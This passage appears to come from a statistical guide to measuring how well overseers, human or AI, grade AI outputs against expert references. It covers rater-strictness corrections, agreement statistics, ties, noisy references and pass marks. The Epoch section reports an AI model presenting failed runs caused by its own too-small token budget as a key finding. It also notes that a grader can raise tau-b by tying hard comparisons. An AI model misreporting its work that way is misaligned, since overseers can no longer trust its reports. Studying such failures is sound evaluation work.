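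Correcting for strictness did not significantly change which models agreed best with people, contrary to the audit's prediction. The audit's prediction that updates would shift strictness but leave agreement with people unchanged also failed. There was no good evidence that models show more halo than trained people. Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved halo among the cheaper models.

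In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used a many-facet Rasch model to compare nine AI models with people who had rated social media comments on a ten-question hate speech scale. All nine were more likely than the median human rater to report signs of hatefulness. But on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models were mostly less likely to report these than their overall strictness predicted. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from the prediction, so one correction per model would not be enough.

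Reversing the order of the questions also affected four of the models' ratings. GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the next-higher rating fell by nearly half.

Sachdeva and Boudol also found step thresholds in the wrong order on the question about violence, even though the models agreed well with one another (an alpha of 0.758). If reaching a 4 from a 3 is easier than reaching a 3 from a 2, then 3 is never the most likely grade, and the experimenter should consider merging it with a neighboring one.

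Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked at what remains after the correction. They fitted one Rasch model to eight people's grades of 1,600 news summaries and another to grades from 17 small open-weight AI models. They then measured how far each summary's grades on each criterion differed from those the Rasch models predicted.

The AI and human graders' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their leftover errors correlated at only 0.15. The AI graders had more trouble judging whether a summary matched its source, and people had more trouble judging whether it was coherent. When the comparison was limited to expert raters and the larger AI models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was only 0.09 for errors. All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so leading models may do better. Still, an experimenter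 shouldn't assume that an automated grader is reliable on outputs that experts find easy to judge.

### A grading plan

Suppose an experiment has 66 outputs from each of two protocols and six expert graders. Having everyone grade everything would take 792 gradings. The following plan takes 312, or 52 per grader:

- All six people grade a linking set of 12 outputs, six from each protocol.
- Each of the other 120 outputs gets two graders. Six people make 15 possible pairs, and each pair grades four randomly chosen outputs from each protocol.

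Every grader then sees 26 outputs from each protocol, so constant differences in strictness cancel out of the comparison between protocols, even without a Rasch model. The Rasch model is still useful for correcting the grades of individual outputs, which the experimenter uses to score the overseers. The experimenter can also include graders in a mixed model when comparing the protocols.

Research on testing supports both parts of the plan. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, found that standard errors were smallest when two raters scored everyone. When most candidates could have only one rater, having all raters score the same linking set worked best. This second design needs fewer gradings, and would take 192 for this experiment. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends a large linking set that covers the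 full range of scores, and found that two human graders link the data better than one human and one automated grader.

Before grading starts, the experts should practice on outputs outside the experiment and discuss their differences. Training has limits, as the differences among TestDaF raters show. Eckes quotes the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who argued that training should aim to make each rater self-consistent and that the remaining differences between raters should be handled statistically. This approach also makes sense for oversight experiments, because pressing experts to agree may lead them all to adopt the same mistake.

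Graders should not know which protocol or overseer an output came from. TestDaF essays originally carried the candidate's full name, but the organizers later replaced it with a number. Shuffling the order of the outputs, as in paired comparisons, also keeps drift in a grader's standards from affecting one protocol more than the other.

One reasonable rule for a five-point scale is to send an output to a third expert if the first two grades differ by two points or more. The third expert grades it without seeing the others' grades. The experimenter then puts all three grades into the Rasch model, because discarding the outlying grade would make the graders look more reliable than they are. This rule won't catch every bad grade, since two lenient graders may agree with each other.

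The experimenter should keep an automated grader's version and prompt fixed, and compare its grades with experts' grades on a sample of outputs. In Sunkavalli's audit, subtracting each model's average error on 10 essays with human grades cut the typical error on new essays from 191 to 167 points, and using 100 essays cut it to 160. Most of the possible improvement came from the first few essays. Even after this correction, the models disagreed with people about which essays were good.

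The experimenter can detect later shifts in the automated grader's scoring by having it regrade the same outputs whenever its version changes. In the audit, regrading 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

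## Measuring how closely overseer scores match expert grades

The statistic used to compare overseers' scores with the experts' reference grades can determine which overseer looks best. Some statistics measure whether an overseer ranks the outputs in the same order as the experts, some measure how far its scores are from the experts' grades, and some measure how often the two are the same, after correcting for chance agreement.

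Suppose experts grade eight hospital reports. Overseer C ranks them perfectly but rates each a point too high, as it did with the three reports earlier. Overseer D gives every report a 3. Overseer E is often a point too high or too low, but its errors cancel out.

| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Overseer C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
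| Overseer D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Overseer E | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

| Statistic | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | **1.00** | undefined | 0.78 |
| Spearman correlation | **1.00** | undefined | 0.74 |
| Kendall's tau-b | **1.00** | undefined | 0.65 |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | **100%** | 25% | 64% |
| Bias | +1.00 | +0.13 | **0.00** |
| Mean absolute error | 1.00 | **0.63** | 0.75 |
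| Mean squared error | 1.00 | 0.88 | **0.75** |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | 0.66 | 0.00 | **0.75** |
| Exact agreement | 0% | **50%** | 25% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.25 | 0.00 | **0.02** |
| Weighted kappa | 0.63 | 0.00 | **0.72** |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58 | 0.05 | **0.74** |

Each overseer, including D, which may not have read the reports, comes first on at least two statistics. Eight reports are also far too few for a real experiment. With so few, the 95 percent interval for E's Pearson correlation runs from about 0.16 to 0.96.

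### The same order

Pearson's correlation is the covariance of two sets of grades divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when plotting one set against the other puts every point on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, with tied outputs each given the average of their ranks.

Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy compare outputs two at a time. Eight reports make 28 pairs. E and the experts put 17 pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders. E alone ties two pairs, the experts alone tie six, and both tie one. The common version of Kendall's statistic, tau-b, is

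tau-b = (same order − opposite order) / √(pairs the overseer doesn't tie × pairs the experts don't tie)

For E this is (17 − 2) / √(25 × 21), or 0.65. Pairwise accuracy with ties counts a shared tie as a correct answer:

pairwise accuracy = (same order + tied by both) / all pairs

This gives E 18/28, or 64 percent. D gets 25 percent because the experts tied seven of the 28 pairs.

None of these statistics penalizes C's leniency. Rank-based statistics also don't account for the size of a difference. As *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) points out, reversing two nearly equal outputs lowers the statistic as much as reversing an excellent one and a terrible one. The paper proposes correlating the score differences within pairs instead.

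Pearson's correlation takes account of the size of differences between scores, but a single extreme value can dominate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an invented example in which adding one outlier produced a Pearson correlation of 0.99, while Kendall's tau was 0.82.

### The same value

Bias is the average of the overseer's grade minus the experts' grade. Mean absolute error is the mean distance used earlier, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. D has the lowest absolute error because half of the reports deserve a 3 and most of the others are one point away from it. E does better than D when the errors are squared, because D's two-point mistake on the worst report then counts four times as much as a one-point mistake.

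The hospital could make C's grades perfect by subtracting 1 from each, but no such adjustment would help D. A Bland-Altman analysis distinguishes the two kinds of error by reporting the bias and the limits of agreement, which are

bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

C's limits are both +1, because C's error never varies. E's limits are −1.8 and +1.8. An experimenter who can calibrate overseers on a few graded reports should therefore care more about the gap between the limits than about the bias.

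The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how well scores match in both order and value. The absolute-agreement version is the single-grader reliability for absolute decisions from the previous section, with the overseer and the experts as the two graders. C's grades give an output variance of 0.98, a strictness variance of 0.50 and no residual, so the ICC is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50), or 0.66. The consistency version leaves out the strictness variance, so it would give C a perfect 1.00.

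Researchers should therefore say which version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) they used. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues had AI models grade 1,200 short exam answers that three instructors had also graded. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, reached an ICC(3,1) of 0.888. By the standard definition, this version measures consistency, so a model that graded every answer too generously by the same amount could score just as well. The paper also reports a bias of only −0.014, which rules out such leniency here.

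### The same category, beyond chance

The formula for Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure used earlier for rubrics, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the grades would match if each grader kept the same mix of grades but assigned them at random. D's grades match the experts' grades on half of the reports, but chance agreement is also 50 percent, so D's kappa is 0.

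Plain kappa treats a near miss as a complete failure, which is why E scores only 0.02. Weighted kappa takes distance into account. With the usual squared weights, it is

weighted kappa = 1 − observed mean squared difference / mean squared difference expected by chance

The expected difference is 2.72 for both C and E, so C gets 1 − 1.00/2.72 = 0.63 and E gets 1 − 0.75/2.72 = 0.72. Weighted kappa is usually the better choice for ordinal grades, though squared weights treat the steps between grades as equal.

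Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The expected disagreement comes from everyone's pooled grades. Alpha works with any number of graders, missing grades and different kinds of scale. The values in the table use squared differences.

### When the mix of outputs changes the score

An overseer can get a lower kappa on one set of reports than on another without judging any less carefully. Suppose it agrees with the experts on 90 of 100 reports. If both spread their grades evenly over the five levels, chance agreement is 20 percent and kappa is 0.88. If both give 90 reports a 3, five a 2 and five a 4, chance agreement is 81.5 percent and kappa is only 0.46. The lower figure is reasonable, since an overseer that gave every report a 3 would also agree with the experts on 90 of them. But experimenters can't fairly compare kappas from sets with very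 different mixes of grades.

Correlation, like reliability, falls when the outputs are about equally good. Suppose an overseer's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the quality of the reports has a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation is 0.82. If the AI system improves and the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.4, the correlation falls to 0.50, although the overseer's errors are the same size. Reporting the mean absolute error and the spread of the experts' grades alongside the correlation lets readers see when this has happened.

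Pooling different tasks can have the opposite effect and make a poor overseer look good. Suppose the AI system writes three reports on an easy question, which the experts grade 3, 4 and 5, and three on a hard one, which they grade 1, 2 and 3. An overseer that gives every easy report a 4 and every hard report a 2 has a pooled correlation of 0.77 with the experts, but it can't distinguish between reports on the same question. Calculating the statistic within each task and then averaging over tasks avoids this problem.

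The experimenter can check for this problem with a grader that isn't given the output. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) does this in its annual test of automatic metrics, which are programs that grade translations much as an overseer grades outputs. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) includes a metric that predicts a translation's quality from the original text alone. For the hospital, an equivalent would be a model that is given only the question and predicts the report's grade. If that model's pooled correlation is high, an overseer's high pooled correlation is poor evidence that it evaluated the reports.

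### Rewarding and punishing ties

Calculating within tasks leaves only a few outputs in each group, so ties matter more. Deutsch and colleagues analyzed English-to-German translations from the 2022 WMT test. Human graders gave equal scores to 53 percent of the pairs of translations of the same text, mostly because neither translation had errors. Some metrics also produced many ties, while others almost never did.

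The versions of Kendall's tau that WMT had used handled these ties badly, in different ways. One counted every tie by the metric as a mistake if the humans had a preference, and ignored pairs that the humans had tied. Under that rule, a metric could raise its score by breaking its ties at random. Doing so would have raised GPT-3.5's score from −0.344 to about 0.15.

Tau-b is also undefined when all the scores in a group are equal, as with D's grades, and researchers usually drop such groups from the average. The metric MaTESe had a tau-b of 0.281 over 773 texts, and Metric-X had 0.270 over 1,133. On those 773 texts, Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe, at 0.296. A metric can therefore raise its tau-b by giving equal scores wherever the comparison is difficult. An overseer could do the same by giving a 3 to every report in a hard group.

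Deutsch and colleagues recommend pairwise accuracy with ties, which is defined for every group. An overseer who grades from 0 to 100 rarely produces exact ties, so they add a step called tie calibration. It counts two scores as tied when their difference is below a threshold, chosen to give the highest accuracy. This allows a fairer comparison with an overseer who grades from 1 to 5.

Accuracy with ties needs a baseline. On the English-to-German data, a metric that gave everything the same score reached 0.534, and the best real metric reached only 0.605. A reader who assumed that guessing scores 0.50 or less would greatly overestimate the weaker metrics. It helps to report the constant metric's accuracy, along with separate results for pairs that the experts tied and pairs that they didn't.

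The best threshold also depends on the data. On Chinese-to-English translations, one metric's best threshold from 2021 worked poorly in 2022, perhaps because ties among the human scores had risen from 23 to 41 percent. Deutsch and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used for scoring. They argue that this treats all metrics equally, but the resulting accuracy may be slightly higher than the same threshold would give on new outputs.

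### Comparing AI systems instead of single outputs

An overseer's average grades may also serve to compare several AI systems. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gives full credit if the overseer and the experts prefer the same system and none if they don't, even when the experts can barely tell the systems apart. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, propose soft pairwise accuracy, which is the average over pairs of systems of

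1 − |p_experts − p_overseer|

Each p is the p-value for system 1 being better than system 2. To compute it, the experimenter repeatedly shuffles the outputs' system labels and counts how often the shuffled difference favors system 1 at least as much as the real one does. A p near 0 is strong evidence that system 1 is better, a p near 1 is strong evidence that system 2 is better, and a p of 0.5 favors neither.

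| Experts' p | Overseer's p | Ordinary credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.48 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.96 |

Soft credit penalizes an overseer for being more or less confident than the experts. An overseer with a p of 0.5 for every pair still scores at least 0.5, so the useful range starts at roughly 0.5.

On data from 2022 and 2023, Thompson and colleagues found 31 percent more statistically significant differences between metrics with the soft version than with the ordinary one. In one language pair, ordinary accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 distinct scores. The soft version therefore separates overseers better, but this doesn't show that its ranking is more correct, because nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics.

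WMT's 2025 test used soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems. For single translations, it used pairwise accuracy with tie calibration and compared only translations of the same text. Other researchers still choose different measures; IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, for example, combines soft pairwise accuracy with tau-b. WMT (2026) again tests metrics on both whole systems and single translations, using human grades from the contrastive version of Error Span Annotation.

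Testing at both levels is important because the results can be very different. These are averages from Lavie and colleagues over 14 language pairs.

| Automatic grader | Whole systems | Translations of the same text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF, which counts character sequences shared with a human translation | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Metric that sees only the original text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

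GPT-4.1 was among the best at ranking translation systems but worse than chrF, a simple character-overlap metric, at ranking individual translations. Averaging over many texts removes much of a grader's random error, so poor individual grades can still produce a good ranking of systems.

Ties may explain some of the language models' low scores on individual translations. Tie calibration can turn small differences into ties, but it can't separate equal scores, and Deutsch and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave equal scores to 47 to 70 percent of pairs. The 2025 texts were also unusually long and difficult, which may also have contributed. Lavie and colleagues say the result needs more analysis. Whatever the cause, an overseer who can tell which of two AI systems writes better reports on average may still not know which of two reports has the leak.

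### What a noisy reference does to the score

All of these statistics compare the overseer with experts who make mistakes. If the experts' errors are unrelated to the overseer's grades, they add to the variance of the reference grades without changing the covariance. The result is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the reference)

In the previous section's example, the reliability for rankings was 0.56 with one grader per output and 0.79 with three. One grader's strictness and noise had a combined variance of 0.5, so the experts' errors add a constant floor to an overseer's mean squared error, equal on average to 0.5 divided by the number of graders.

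| | Against true quality | Against one grader | Against three graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, perfect overseer | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Correlation, good overseer | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Mean squared error, better overseer | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Mean squared error, worse overseer | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.77 |

The worse overseer's true squared error is twice the better one's, but measured against a single grader it is only 38 percent larger. The overseers' ranking stays the same on average, but the difference is harder to detect. Two equally good overseers could get correlations of 0.60 in one study and 0.71 in another if the studies used different numbers of graders.

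An experimenter can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the reliability. This requires an accurate reliability figure. If the observed correlation is 0.65 and the experimenter underestimates the reliability as 0.40, the result is 1.03, which is impossible for a correlation. The correction also assumes that the overseer and the experts make unrelated errors. Shared errors inflate the observed correlation, and the correction inflates it further. It's best to publish the uncorrected correlation as well.

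Pairwise accuracy doesn't follow this formula, but it also has a limit below 100 percent when the reference is noisy. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) therefore recommends publishing an estimated upper bound for each dataset, so readers can see how much room for improvement is left.

### Agreement between experts is a benchmark, not a ceiling

Researchers often compare the overseer's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. This benchmark is useful, but an overseer can exceed it. When two experts each have a reliability of 0.56, their grades correlate at 0.56 because both sets contain errors. A perfect overseer would correlate with either expert at 0.75. The overseer with a true correlation of 0.80 would reach 0.60, still above the experts' 0.56. HealthBench's automated graders likewise scored above physicians.

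If the errors are independent, an overseer that scores above 0.56 tracks true quality better than a single expert, whose grades correlate with true quality at 0.75. It may still do worse than a panel, since the average of three experts' grades correlates with true quality at 0.89. If the overseer has learned to copy the experts' shared mistakes, it may be no better than one expert.

The comparison also has to use the same reference for the overseer and the single expert. The good overseer scores 0.71 against the average of three experts, and comparing this with the 0.56 between two single experts would exaggerate the overseer's lead. A fairer method is to leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the overseer with the average of the other two. In this example, the expert would score 0.63 and the overseer 0.68. WMT's 2025 data allow a similar check because most translations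 have two independent human annotations, so researchers can score one as if it were an automatic metric.

### When several grades are defensible

The correction for noise assumes that each output has one true quality and that experts whose grades differ from it are wrong. But sometimes a single expert would accept more than one grade. Because of the leak, an expert might give the hospital report a 2 if the hospital is about to act on it, or a 3 if it's a first draft, and the expert may not be able to tell from the instructions which applies.

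Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They object mainly to forced choice, where the grader must pick a single answer. Suppose six of ten experts think that only a 2 is defensible, and four think that both a 2 and a 3 are. If those four all choose 2, the reference grades look unanimous. If they all choose 3, the grades look like a 6–4 dispute. The experts' views are the same in both cases, and their forced choices alone can't reveal them.

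Guerdan and colleagues instead recommend asking experts to select every grade they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. The reference is then the share of experts who accept each grade, which in this example is 1.0 for a grade of 2 and 0.4 for a grade of 3. The overseer answers the same way, and the experimenter adds up the squared differences between its answers and the experts' shares.

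| Overseer accepts | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Only 2 | (1 − 1)² + (0 − 0.4)² | 0.16 |
| 2 or 3 | (1 − 1)² + (1 − 0.4)² | 0.36 |
| Only 3 | (0 − 1)² + (1 − 0.4)² | 1.36 |
| Only 4 | (0 − 1)² + (0 − 0.4)² + (1 − 0)² | 2.16 |

The researchers tested the approach on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with nine commercial models as judges. They chose the best judge by each of several agreement statistics, then measured how well that judge filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen with forced-choice statistics performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen with response sets. In one toxicity task, the standard method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second to last, while response sets put Mistral Small first.

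These results depend on an assumption about the human graders. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the graders' response sets. They varied how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, using a range of values estimated from the AI judges. The study is good evidence that forced choice can lead to selecting the wrong judge, but the 31 percent figure may not apply to real experts.

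The simplest remedy is to write instructions that remove the ambiguity, for example by telling experts to grade every report as if the hospital will act on it tomorrow. Where that isn't possible, experts can give response sets. If the experimenter already has forced-choice grades, collecting both kinds of answer for a small sample may be enough. In the simulations, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

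With forced choices only, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the full distribution of the experts' answers with the judge's, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over grades of h × log(h / m)

Here h is the share of experts who chose a grade, and m is the probability that the judge gives it. This measure did nearly as well as response sets until about 20 to 30 percent of the people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. It requires running the judge several times on each output, which is easy with a model but usually impractical with a human overseer. It also ignores the distance between grades, so with ordinal grades it can penalize a judge as heavily for being one point off as for being three points off.

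Response sets take experts more time, and they only work for scales with a fixed set of answers. They can also make the test too easy. If experts accept 2, 3 and 4 for most reports, D, which gives every report a 3, will look nearly perfect. The experimenter should report how many grades the experts accepted on average, and include some reports whose defects leave little room for disagreement.

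## Turning grades into pass or fail

The hospital has to decide whether to act on a report, and a developer who trains on an overseer's scores may have to decide whether to keep an output. Because these decisions have two outcomes, experimenters often split grades into two classes at a pass mark. This also lets them use accuracy and macro-F1 again.

The result depends on the pass mark, though. The experts and overseer B rated the original hospital report 2, while overseer A rated it 4. With a pass mark of 3, the experts and B fail the report and A passes it, so B is right and A is wrong. With a pass mark of 2, everyone passes the report, so A is right too.

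For example, Overseer C ranks the eight reports from the previous section perfectly but scores them a point too high, D gives every report a 3, and E makes errors in both directions.

| Pass mark | Reports the experts pass | C's correct verdicts | D's correct verdicts | E's correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 of 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 of 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

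D passes every report at the two lower pass marks and fails every report at the two higher ones. Its accuracy therefore equals the baseline of always giving the more common verdict. That baseline ranges from 75 to 100 percent, depending on the mark. An accuracy of 75 percent only matches it at marks of 3 and 4 and is worse at the others.

C does badly with a pass mark of 4 only because it grades leniently. With its own pass mark of 5, it would be right about all eight reports.

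An overseer's mean absolute error is its total number of wrong verdicts across all four pass marks, divided by eight. An experimenter who picks one pass mark keeps only one row of the table.

Real pass rates also depend heavily on the pass mark. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated AI outputs for more than 6,000 kinds of workplace task on a scale of 1 to 9. A 7 meant the output was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. With a pass mark of 7, 60 percent of outputs passed, compared with 49.7 percent at 8 and 27 percent at 9. An overseer who approved everything would therefore have been right 60 percent of the time with a pass mark of 7 and 27 percent of the time with a pass mark of 9.

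### How much information a cut loses

Suppose two protocols produce outputs whose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages differ by a small amount d. With n outputs per protocol, the difference between the averages has a sampling variance of 2/n. The strength of the evidence is the squared difference divided by its variance:

evidence from grades = d² × n / 2

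Now put the pass mark c standard deviations above the average. Φ(c) is the share of outputs below the mark, and φ(c) is the height of the normal curve there. Shifting the average by d changes the pass rate by about φ(c) × d, because only outputs close to the mark cross it. The difference in pass rates has a variance of 2 × Φ(c) × (1 − Φ(c)) / n, so

evidence from pass rates = φ(c)² × d² × n / (2 × Φ(c) × (1 − Φ(c)))

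Dividing the second by the first gives the fraction of the information that survives the cut:

fraction kept = φ(c)² / (Φ(c) × (1 − Φ(c)))

| Mark, in standard deviations above the average | Outputs that pass | Fraction kept | Outputs needed to match 100 graded ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 50% | 0.64 | 157 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.44 | 228 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.27 | 372 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.13 | 763 |

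A pass mark below the average loses as much information as one equally far above it. A five-point grade already holds less information than a continuous one, so going from five grades to two loses somewhat less than the table shows. A pass mark that nearly every output fails still loses a great deal.

Medical researchers have had this problem for decades. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (van Zwet, 2026) summarizes a study of 21,435 clinical trials by Erik van Zwet, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. Trials with two-valued outcomes had more participants on average than those with numerical outcomes, but larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The researchers had apparently enlarged their samples to compensate, but not by enough. Some of these outcomes, such as death, have only two values, so some of the loss of information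 was unavoidable.

A cut also makes experts look less consistent. If two experts' grades are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, the chance that both put an output on the same side of the median is

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

If two experts' grades correlate at 0.7 and the pass mark is the average grade, they agree on pass or fail for 75 percent of outputs, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. Raising the mark to one standard deviation above the average increases agreement to 85 percent, but two experts who each passed a random 16 percent of outputs would agree 73 percent of the time. When one expert passes an output at that higher mark, the other passes it only 53 percent of the time, so an overseer scored on finding the few good outputs would be judged against labels that the experts often disagree on.

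### A test that every model failed

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested AI models on its own staff's work. In the November 2026 round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task, so grading them pass or fail at that standard would rate all six the same. But when people graded the work by hand against the same standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's index of general capability also misses this difference, since the two models roughly tie on it.

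The pass mark also affected the result. On one task, the analysis of a data center, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect from a contractor. If that level had been the pass mark, those two models would not have scored zero.

But the zeros are informative. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*, their account of the previous round, that a score of 100 percent means Epoch could safely automate the task, and that 65 percent is still a failure. The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so small that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person could not fix that by adding the missing 35 percent, because the experiment has to be run again. Hong and colleagues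 also note that the points may come mostly from the easier criteria. A reader who saw only the averages could easily think the models had done about two-thirds of the job.

There are two reasons to interpret the zeros cautiously. First, the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model that fails all 11 could still have a true pass rate as high as 24 percent on similar tasks, using a one-sided 95 percent limit. Second, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Removing tasks that models pass makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but it tends to keep pass rates low.

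### The case for a pass mark

The best argument for a pass mark is that averages let good work make up for bad work. If a hospital receives one superb report and one with a leak, the superb report doesn't undo the leak. A reader named Mathias, commenting on van Zwet's post, gives an example of two groups with the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2. If the cut is half a unit below the average, 31 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second fall below it. Comparing averages would miss this difference. Van Zwet replied that whether such a difference is spurious is partly a matter of opinion. For an oversight protocol it seems real, since preventing disasters is valuable even if the average report is no better.

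A difference in pass rates is also easier to understand than a 0.3-point difference in average grades, and using pass rates doesn't require assuming that going from 1 to 2 is as big an improvement as going from 4 to 5. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a 2026 paper on coronary care, says that thresholds fixed in advance can be a reasonable compromise when there are too few events to fit a more complicated model. That argument is weaker here, because comparing two average grades doesn't require a complicated model.

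However, a binary decision doesn't require binary data. Another reader of van Zwet's post observes that a track coach doesn't replace stopwatch times with "fast" and "slow" just because each runner either makes the team or doesn't. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, likewise states that statistical analysis doesn't need categories, even though decisions do.

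An experimenter can even estimate pass rates without counting passes. The distributional method, which Sauzet (2018), in *DistdichoR a R Package for the distributional dichotomisation of continuous outcomes*, made available as software, calculates them from the full set of grades. If the grades are roughly normal,

pass rate = 1 − Φ((mark − average grade) / standard deviation)

Suppose two protocols lead to reports with average rubric scores of 60 and 63 percent, both with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the pass mark is 70 percent. If we assume the scores are normally distributed, the estimated pass rates are 15.9 and 24.2 percent. With 100 reports per protocol, the standard error of the difference is about 4.0 points, compared with 5.6 points for counting passes, so the 8.3-point difference is statistically significant only when we estimate the rates from the distribution. The assumption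 about the distribution's shape matters most when the pass mark is far from the average. If a few reports are disastrous and the rest are fine, counting passes is safer.

### Where to put the mark

Educational testing has standard methods for setting a pass mark. In William Angoff's 1971 method, a panel of experts imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass. Each panelist estimates the chance that this candidate would get each question right. The estimates for each question are averaged across the panel, and the sum of these averages is the pass mark. An experimenter can set a pass mark for the hospital rubric in the same way, using its criteria in place of questions.

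| Criterion | Points | Chance that a borderline report meets it | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only on records not used for training | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Answers the question | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Checks patients with incomplete records | 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| The program runs | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Cites every source | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Describes a correlation as a cause | −3 | 50% | −1.5 |

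The expected points add up to 9.8 out of 15, so the pass mark is 65 percent. The better report passes with 73 percent, while the patched and original reports fail with 53 and 20 percent.

People find it hard to estimate such chances for an imaginary report, so panels often discuss their estimates and revise them after seeing real results. The experts can also look at finished reports and pick out the ones they consider borderline. The median score of those reports becomes the mark. This is probably easier for most experts, but it works only if the set contains enough borderline reports. With either method, the experimenter should publish how much the panelists differed. If three panelists set the mark at 55, 65 and 75 percent, the average has a standard error of almost 6 points.

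Another weakness of a pass mark on the total score is that a report with the leak but no other fault would pass, with 10 out of 15, or 67 percent. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of freelance jobs, avoids this by counting a job as complete only if the work meets every critical and important criterion. It also reports a graded score, so near misses remain visible.

According to Scale AI, an AI's work passes in the Remote Labor Index, another benchmark of freelance projects, if judges consider it at least as good as the human standard for the project. This makes the pass mark concrete, but a careless freelancer would set a lower mark than a careful one.

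If the experimenter can estimate the costs of mistakes, they imply a mark directly. Accepting an output is worthwhile when the chance that it is good enough exceeds

cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false fail)

Suppose acting on a bad report costs the hospital $90,000, and rejecting a good one costs $10,000 in repeated work. The hospital should accept a report only if it has at least a 90 percent chance of being good enough. To set the pass mark, the experimenter can look for the lowest score at which nine in ten reports turned out to be usable. If the report is only a first draft and acting on a bad one also costs $10,000, a 50 percent chance is enough. Two hospitals with the same experts and the same reports could therefore reasonably use different pass marks.

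### Keeping the choice of mark from deciding the result

The experimenter should fix the cutoff for a pass before seeing any overseer's scores. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, objected to a method for cancer research because it derived the cutoff from the data being analyzed. The REMARK guide warns against trying several cutoffs and keeping the one with the smallest p-value. One of van Zwet's readers recalls an article whose authors got the result they wanted only by splitting an index at its median.

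Splitting grades at the median is common, can be specified before the experiment, and loses the least information. But it passes about half of the reports however bad they are, so the result doesn't show whether a report is fit for the hospital to use.

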